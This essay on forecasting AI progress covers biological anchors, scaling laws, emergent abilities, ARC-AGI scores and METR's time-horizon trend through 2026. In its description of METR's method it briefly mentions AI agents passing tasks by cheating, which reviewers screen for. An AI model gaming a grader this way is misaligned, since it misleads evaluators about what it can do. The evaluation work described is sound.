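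If growth is steady, the rest is division. Suppose the requirement is G orders of magnitude above the largest training run so far, and that spending, hardware prices and algorithms contribute s, h and a orders of magnitude a year. Then

years to wait = G/(s + h + a)

The sum s + h + a is the growth of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms.

| Gap, in orders of magnitude | Wait at 0.5 a year | Wait at 1.25 a year |
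|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 years | 6.4 years |
| 10 | 20 years | 8 years |
| 12 | 24 years | 9.6 years |

At the slower rate, a forecaster who gets the requirement wrong by a factor of 100 is therefore off by four years. Getting the rate wrong can more than double the wait. Most of the early argument was about the anchors, although the date depended more on the rates.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about dangers from advanced AI, criticized the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains in 1988 and expected human-level machines by about 2010. He also noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. A brain and a computer might use operations as differently as they use electricity, so equal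 numbers of operations need not mean equal abilities. Yudkowsky expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant, probably well before 2050, because many people were looking for one.

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was more useful for setting a rough bound than for picking a year. On his blog, Cold Takes, he conceded that the report "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error, which he thought unlikely. But he argued that if brute force would work by some date, cleverer methods should work sooner. This reply supports the forecast only if brute force would be enough, which is the same linking assumption as before. And because a bound of this kind means transformative AI could come much earlier, the even-odds date is a poor guide to when to start preparing.

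Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would advance but roughly right about when. No new method has replaced deep learning, and measured progress has mostly stayed smooth. But Yudkowsky had argued for an early date because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better first, and the first possibility now looks correct. His 20-watt comparison now looks weaker. Electricity did not limit AI in Moravec's day, whereas adding computation has reliably improved language models. That makes computation a more sensible input to track, though it doesn't show that the amount a brain uses is the right basis for a forecast.

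### How the forecast has fared

Transformative AI, in Cotra's sense, has not arrived, so the even-odds date is still untested, but there are six years of data on the inputs. In 2025, John Crox compared these data with Cotra's assumptions and those of Tom Davidson, who published an extended version of the model in 2023. Astral Codex Ten reports that both had forecast spending and hardware prices well, which meant anticipating an enormous boom in data centres. But Cotra expected algorithms to become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient.

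Alexander writes that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. (He also gives 3.6 as the actual growth of raw computation, so the forecast figure may be a mistake.) Taken at face value, the two rates are 1.03 and 0.56 orders of magnitude a year. Starting in 2020, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in about 2032 at the first rate and 2042 at the second. Cotra's own date was later still because she assumed spending growth would slow after the first years. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference between the two rates. When Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

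Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition networks by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best network of 2019 needed 44 times less training computation than AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, to perform equally well, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers improve performance on a single well-defined test faster than they improve everything a transformative system must do. Later research suggested that she should have assumed a faster rate, because AlexNet's level of performance had become easy to reach and gains are larger on tasks at the frontier. Even the unadjusted rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been too low.

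A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspects that even if Cotra had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, social pressure might have led her to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had hardly any other studies to choose from. The reader answered that when Cotra moved her date to about 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes to the model, and none of them was simply a faster rate for algorithms. We can't know what Cotra would have done, but the exchange shows that a forecaster can adjust many inputs. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made a criticism that is easier to act on. The model treated the rates of algorithmic progress and hardware prices as fixed numbers instead of ranges, so it was too confident and gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates that many forecasters now think likely.

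The formula adds the rates as if algorithms improved by the same factor at every scale, a weakness that better data may not fix. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique gives a 1.1-fold saving at 10^20 operations and a fourfold saving at 10^25. Some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms would then disappear if computation stopped growing.

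Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 operations per training run. They found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, far below the threefold yearly rate for large models. Davidson's point would lead us to expect this difference, though Patel and Han used only public data and methods. Their result also suggests that much "algorithmic" progress comes from choosing better training text, and those gains may not continue at the same pace.

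Estimates of the overall rate of algorithmic progress differ so much that Cotra's formula can give very different dates. The standard study puts the rate at about threefold a year, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) at sixfold, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) at between 16-fold and 60-fold. The MIRI estimate is for how fast the compute needed to match existing AI abilities falls. Developers who are catching up can copy what others have worked out, so it would be a mistake to use that estimate in Cotra's formula without adjustment.

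### Training computation in 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, gives figures that AI companies usually keep secret. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates have typically been too high. backslashN notes that the count includes the reinforcement learning that follows a model's initial training on text. A commenter there adds that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

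Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020. Reaching 10^26 six years later would mean growth of 3.2-fold a year, and most of the 2026 Claude models imply slower growth than that. If Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms contributing 1.3-fold, she expected raw computation to grow about 2.8-fold. Her forecast of raw computation may therefore have been nearly right for these models, but they turned out far more capable than she would have expected from that much computation.

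Kaplan's account is hard to reconcile with Alexander's statement that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". By the yearly rates Alexander reports, raw computation contributed slightly more than algorithms. Anthropic may be unusual. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another of its founders, believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. The two accounts also measure different things. Researchers use large amounts of computation on experiments that lead to better algorithms, and the total for the final training run includes none of it. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company could therefore need ever larger data centres even if the training run that Cotra's method tracks hardly grew.

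Lawmakers have also relied on training compute. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that Anthropic supported as a starting point. McCandlish now says that such a threshold can miss highly capable models, and since June 2026 the company has recommended 10^25 instead. backslashN worries that international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters have the same problem, because a developer with better algorithms could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small to be monitored.

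## From falling language-model loss to new abilities

The number of operations in a training run measures how much computation a developer used. Using more reliably lowers a language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Developers have been able to forecast loss accurately since about 2020. The weak part of a forecast based on loss is the linking assumption that a lower loss will bring the abilities people want, such as writing software or checking a proof.

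### What loss measures

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigns probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss on that token is −ln p. Developers average this loss over a large body of text that the model was not trained on. An average loss of 2 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 13.5 per cent. No model can reach an average of zero, because the preceding text does not fully determine what comes next.

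In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Some of the trends they reported held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Formulas of this kind are called scaling laws. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one that separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

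L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. The other two terms are the loss added because the model and its training text are finite.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for text | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
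| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold, and tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.5 per cent to Gopher's 60.

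The floor is less certain than the formula suggests. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data in 2024, they estimated the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Forecasters who fit S-curves have the same trouble estimating ceilings.

Scaling laws work very well, though, near the range of the data they were fitted to. Shortly after OpenAI began training GPT-4, it accurately forecast the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI also predicted well how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, except for the easiest group. But it reported in 2023 that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, a model had to judge whether a bet had been wise without being swayed by how the bet turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test,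 but GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

A developer could have used Hoffmann's formula to predict that Chinchilla's loss would be about 0.05 lower than Gopher's. The formula includes nothing about bets, programs or exams, so the developer could not have used it to predict that this lower loss would come with a seven-point gain on MMLU.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In a 2022 paper, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. They plotted published results for several model families against training computation. GPT-3 models scored near zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing,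 while those trained with 30 to 50 times as much computation did far better.

Another of their examples shows the risk of explaining a lack of improvement too quickly. In the Word in Context test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design, which reads only from left to right, might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which also reads from left to right, later beat chance simply by being much larger.

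Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from how answers were scored. They tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they marked each answer simply right or wrong, ability seemed to appear suddenly. When they counted how many symbols needed changing to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they also found that the smaller models scored slightly above chance rather than zero.

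They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which many of Wei's examples came. More than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the model's answer to match the reference answer exactly, and the other gives credit only when the model rates the correct option highest. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image-processing networks by replacing a smooth measure of success with an all-or-nothing one.

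Wei and his co-authors had partly anticipated this. They noted that scoring by exact match could hide gradual progress, and showed that on some tasks the loss on the correct answer was already falling while accuracy was still flat. The two papers differ mainly over whether to attribute such a jump to the model or to the scoring method, and less over the data.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent,

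P(success) = p^n

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

When a model's error rate per step falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the share of 20-step tasks it finishes rises from 12 per cent to 82 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores for whole tasks might think the model had suddenly learned something, because those scores don't show the error rate per step.

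This explains how steady improvement can produce a jump. The jump still matters, because a customer who needs a correct sum can't use one with a wrong digit. To predict when it will come, a forecaster also needs the curve for individual steps, which few benchmarks report, and the number of steps, which may not be obvious even for an everyday task. If the model is 95 per cent accurate on each step and the task turns out to have 40 steps instead of 20, the success rate is 13 per cent instead of 36.

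If the steps are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the success rate. A model that checks its work can repair a bad step, so it succeeds more often than the formula predicts. A model may also get every step right or every step wrong depending on whether it reads the instructions correctly, and its average accuracy per step is then a poor guide to its success rate.

Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, even when scored with smoother measures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of what researchers can learn from small models, also concludes that a well-chosen metric removes some of the irregularity but not all of it. The scoring critique is therefore a reason to look for gradual progress when a score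 is flat, but forecasters may not find any.

### Predicting task scores from loss

A forecaster who can predict loss could use a second formula to convert it into task scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used existing data on such conversions to check how often task performance, after a suitable transformation, followed a straight line as models grew. They found a close fit in only 39 per cent of cases. In other cases performance rose abruptly, got worse with scale, or got worse and then better. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

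Averaging over tokens makes loss predictable, but it can also hide a new skill. Suppose that one token in a thousand is a digit that a model can predict only by doing arithmetic. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on those tokens. If it learns to do the arithmetic perfectly, its average loss falls by only 0.0023, about a twentieth of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla.

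*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to recover this lost information by training a neural network to forecast task scores from the losses on individual tokens, without assuming that the scores follow any particular curve. Across 66 tasks, the network outperformed the usual method, which fits an S-curve to average loss, by 44 per cent on average. But a network of this kind learns from examples of how scores have changed before, so its forecasts are less reliable for an ability that no model has yet shown.

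Loss tracks ability closely when models train on the same data. As *Small-Scale Experiments* describes, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that such models have about the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if they differ in size, design and the way they split text into tokens. This relationship does not hold when the training data differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compares models trained with equal computation on different mixtures of text, and finds that they score differently on tests of common sense and reasoning.

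This condition is a serious limitation, because developers change their data all the time. Patel and Han found that better data improved training efficiency more than better designs did between 2019 and 2025. A conversion from loss to ability fitted to last year's text may therefore be wrong for next year's model, because the data has improved.

Since late 2024, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 have created a further problem for forecasts based on loss. Reinforcement learning trains these models to write out long chains of working before they answer. It rewards correct answers rather than lower loss on ordinary text, so even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed one of the largest improvements of the period.

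### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Another approach is to leave loss out and forecast from test scores themselves. The difficulty is that a single benchmark is informative only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero on it, and within a year or two strong ones reach saturation, where nearly all of them solve nearly everything. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, joins many short records into one long one. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

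score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve again, with capability in place of time. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The slope shows how quickly scores rise around that point, and it depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. The method can compare two models that never took the same test if a chain of other models and tests connects them. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

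The units are arbitrary, so the scale is fixed by setting the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit used no dates or figures for computation, so the fairly straight line that appears when capability is plotted against time was not built into the method.

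They also tested the line as a forecast. Extended from September 2024, it would have been slightly too low a year later, because reasoning models arrived just after that September. They chose the date to make the test as hard as possible, so a slight underestimate is a good result. When they allowed the line to bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024, with growth nearly twice as fast afterwards. Their method for spotting such bends is not very reliable, since it falsely detected acceleration 38 per cent of the time in simulated data that had none.

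The same scale gives an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, capability rises with the logarithm of training computation F:

C = k × ln F + b

A better recipe has a higher b. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, or about six. But this estimate is sensitive to k, which differs between the three families. Using k from the two older families gives a four- or fivefold improvement in efficiency a year, while using k from Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold improvement. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 to 50, so the figure of six is a poor basis for a precise date.

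Using one number for capability assumes that models that are better at one thing are generally better at everything. The fit is good for benchmarks with plenty of data, but there are exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The scale also depends on which tests people have written, and these lean toward mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the scale without any change in the models.

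Ho and colleagues extend their line to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028, but they acknowledge that it is unclear what such a score means. They translate scores into time horizons, the length of task that a model can finish. Without a link like this, even a forecaster who fully trusts the line can't say which jobs a model scoring 4.4 could do.

### The flat line on ARC-AGI

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, has remained difficult for language models for longer than most benchmarks have. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no knowledge, and memorising answers should not help because each puzzle is different.

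GPT-3 scored 0 per cent on the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent four years later, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. Developers scaled up their models more than 10,000-fold over roughly the same years. Then, in December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with far more computation.

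The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles often combine several rules or require a sequence of steps, though at least two ordinary people had solved each one. The Decoder reported that every language model that answered without first reasoning scored zero, including GPT-4.5. Scores were flat across several generations of GPT, but those generations were not tested years apart on this version. The long period of flat scores was on the 2019 version.

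| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| May 2025 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | Best competition entry | 24.0% |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, with software that repeatedly refines its answers | 54% |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |

The May figure comes from *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), which treats scores below 5 per cent as noise. ARC Prize (2025) published the December 2025 scores. The latest figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that four teams passed 85 per cent, the level required for the grand prize. The scores do not all come from the same hidden set of puzzles, but the designers matched the sets to be about equally hard for people.

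Competition entries must run without internet access on modest hardware. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard using an openly available language model and four graphics cards. Several copies of the model write and test small programs that might transform the grids, and another copy revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many improvements working together, not to any one idea.

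### What the zeros could have told a forecaster

Systems with a wide range of abilities can score zero on the same test. A system that solves 3 per cent of puzzles like these on average has about a 5 per cent chance of solving none on a test of 100. If each puzzle takes 20 correct steps, that system gets about 84 per cent of steps right. So a system that gets five steps in six right could score zero, just like one that gets every step wrong.

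The common scale also suggests that a flat line on a benchmark chart can hide improvement. On the scale's S-curve, scores of 0.1, 3, 50 and 97 per cent are almost equally far apart in capability. A model that moves from 0.1 to 3 per cent has therefore improved about as much as one that moves from 3 to 50, but the first improvement is hard to see on an ordinary chart. Other benchmarks could have revealed this improvement. In May 2025, o3 scored 53 per cent on the older ARC test and o1-pro, on a low setting, scored 23 per cent, while both models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 were too low to distinguish from noise. But nobody can place a new benchmark on the scale until some model does reasonably well on it. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest and hardest tests are probably too high for this reason.

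The flat stretch on the 2019 test did suggest that enlarging the same kind of model would not solve the puzzles soon, and this has held up. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the latest models still do poorly on the original puzzles if they have to answer without reasoning. But all the points on the line came from models that answered immediately, so the line could not show what would happen when models were allowed to reason first. Ord describes o3, which did reason first, as a step off the line.

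The designers at ARC Prize drew a broader conclusion in June 2025. After testing reasoning systems from every major laboratory, they reported "complete failure" on ARC-AGI-2 and said they were very confident that AGI still needed new ideas. Six months later, the best system solved more than half the puzzles. Its refinement loop may have been a new idea, but if so, the need for new ideas was no reason to expect a long wait.

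The designers looked for puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI, so low first scores were almost guaranteed. Those scores were useful evidence that such puzzles existed, but they gave no information about how fast scores would rise.

Like the zeros, the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores may be misleading, because heavy practice on similar puzzles could raise scores much more than it improves reasoning in general. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on huge numbers of ARC-like puzzles, whether or not their developers intended it. While solving one, Gemini 3 referred to the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 stands for green, although nobody had told it the code. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard, and presumably it can do little else.

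The foundation designed its next test, ARC-AGI-3, to be harder to prepare for. It puts a system into small games without telling it the rules or the aim, and counts the moves it needs. In March 2026 the leading models scored below 1 per cent. The set-up was part of the problem, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent under the foundation's standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, but with that software Astra used fewer than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

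Practice on puzzle grids can't easily explain success at unfamiliar games, so this result makes it more likely that the earlier rise reflected a real gain in reasoning. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games are small and closed, with fixed rules. The organization is preparing a fourth test, on inventing new ideas, for early 2027. If the designers again choose tasks that current models fail, the first scores will again be close to zero.

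## Whether the METR time-horizon trend will continue

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of finishing it drops to 50%. This length, called the model's time horizon, has no upper limit, unlike scores on ARC-AGI and other benchmarks. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, and METR's chart of them has become the best-known trend line in AI forecasting. As with the altitude and speed records, a forecaster can ask whether the trend will continue before deciding what it would lead to.

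### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 1 hour and 4 hours average to 2.
2. An AI agent attempts the same task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Reviewers then look for attempts that passed by cheating.
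3. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis.
4. The human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter time at which it crosses 80 per cent.

The curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly a half. Solving for a chance of 80 per cent gives

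80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On the resulting curve, GPT-5's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, from 89 per cent at ten minutes to 50 per cent at 2 hours 17 minutes and 26 per cent at eight hours.

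The chance of success is also an average over different tasks. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the time an AI can work unattended. On tasks they can do, agents are usually several times faster than people. Each task must be a single piece of work, since a thousand one-hour problems do not amount to a thousand-hour task. The people METR times are new to each task, as a new employee would be, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project.

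### Sixteen doublings since 2019

*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* gives the first value in the series as two seconds, for GPT-2. Most of the later values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that expanded the task set from 170 tasks to 228.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
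| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | About a working week |

In March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 account for this, but those for the earlier 2025 models may be slightly high. The last row comes from a new set of tasks that METR introduced on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added some far longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, and that models remain weaker at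 work that needs judgement.

Going from a time horizon of two seconds to one of forty hours takes sixteen doublings. The horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and about every four and a half months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6.

| Estimate | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first paper, March 2025 | 2019–2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
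| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | Recent models | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for the November update, citing The Information. The three estimates from January use almost the same data and differ only in where the trend line starts. Changing the tasks also changes the slope. For models since 2023, the old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the new set gave 131 days. METR thinks the added tasks were of a slightly different difficulty, which lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by more than half.

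### Forecasts that were too fast or too slow

By early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that time horizons would jump suddenly, because developers were about to put far more computation into reinforcement learning. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, describes a scenario in which horizons would have reached eight hours by that August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, which was faster than before but not a sudden jump.

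The AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast, used a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the curve put the 80 per cent horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and doubted that any model would come close. The commenter was right, since even Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80 per cent horizon of only about 70 minutes.

Other forecasts underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and now works at METR, predicted the 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend of slightly less than two doublings a year implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised that to a median of 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with a one in five chance of less than about 15 hours and the same chance of more than about 40.

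By 5 March, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these forecasts were much too conservative. Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra found it hard to believe that, after another ten months of such progress, agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. The November figure of about a working week is close to the top of Cotra's January range, though METR obtained it with different tasks.

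Cotra's forecast depended more on which part of the record it extended than on anything else. Starting from five hours in late November 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives 21 hours at the end of 2026, one of 131 days gives 42, and one of 89 days gives about 115. The 131-day trend, which starts in 2023, did best, but METR published it two weeks after Cotra made the forecast. The data available in January did not show that 2023 was the right year to start from.

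### An S-curve that levelled off too soon

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as they supported exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's midpoint fell on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate, growth had been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared.

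A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. METR's figures at that time gave the best models of mid-2025 horizons of between an hour and a half and two hours, so a midpoint in mid-2025 would imply a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December, but the preprint's 15 models did not include it. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6, whose horizon was more than three times the implied ceiling.

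The fitting method helps to explain such a low ceiling. Ge and his co-authors minimised squared errors in minutes. A curve that puts GPT-4 at ten minutes instead of five adds 25 to the total, while one that puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at double its 173 minutes adds about 30,000. The last few models therefore determine nearly the whole shape, and they lie close to a straight line, as points in the middle of an S-curve would. METR fits logarithms, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for every model. The S-curve had a much smaller squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that this comparison is unfair because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that quantity.

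They also proposed a more interesting model, which treats a horizon as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants, and each technology follows its own S-curve. "Base" covers what a model gains from its size, data and ordinary training, and "reasoning" covers the training that began with o1 in 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each part levels off, and finally stops growing. This resembles the envelope curve that Stine saw in transport, except that the effects of these technologies multiply, whereas jet engines replaced propellers.

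The fit put the midpoint for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Until about July 2026 the model's projection stayed close to METR's seven-month trend, and after that it flattened. The seven-month trend stood at around six hours by then, and an S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the plateau would have been somewhere near ten hours. Opus 4.6 had passed that in February, and by September GPT-6 Astra was at about four times that level. (METR's original exponential was also too low, since it would not have reached 12 hours until early 2027.)

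The paper offers its two-part model as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which it also calls plausible. Its dates were wrong, but later AI models have not refuted the underlying idea that steady growth may depend on a supply of new techniques. If reasoning was one such technique, someone has to find the next one, and the paper is right that the curve cannot show whether anyone will.

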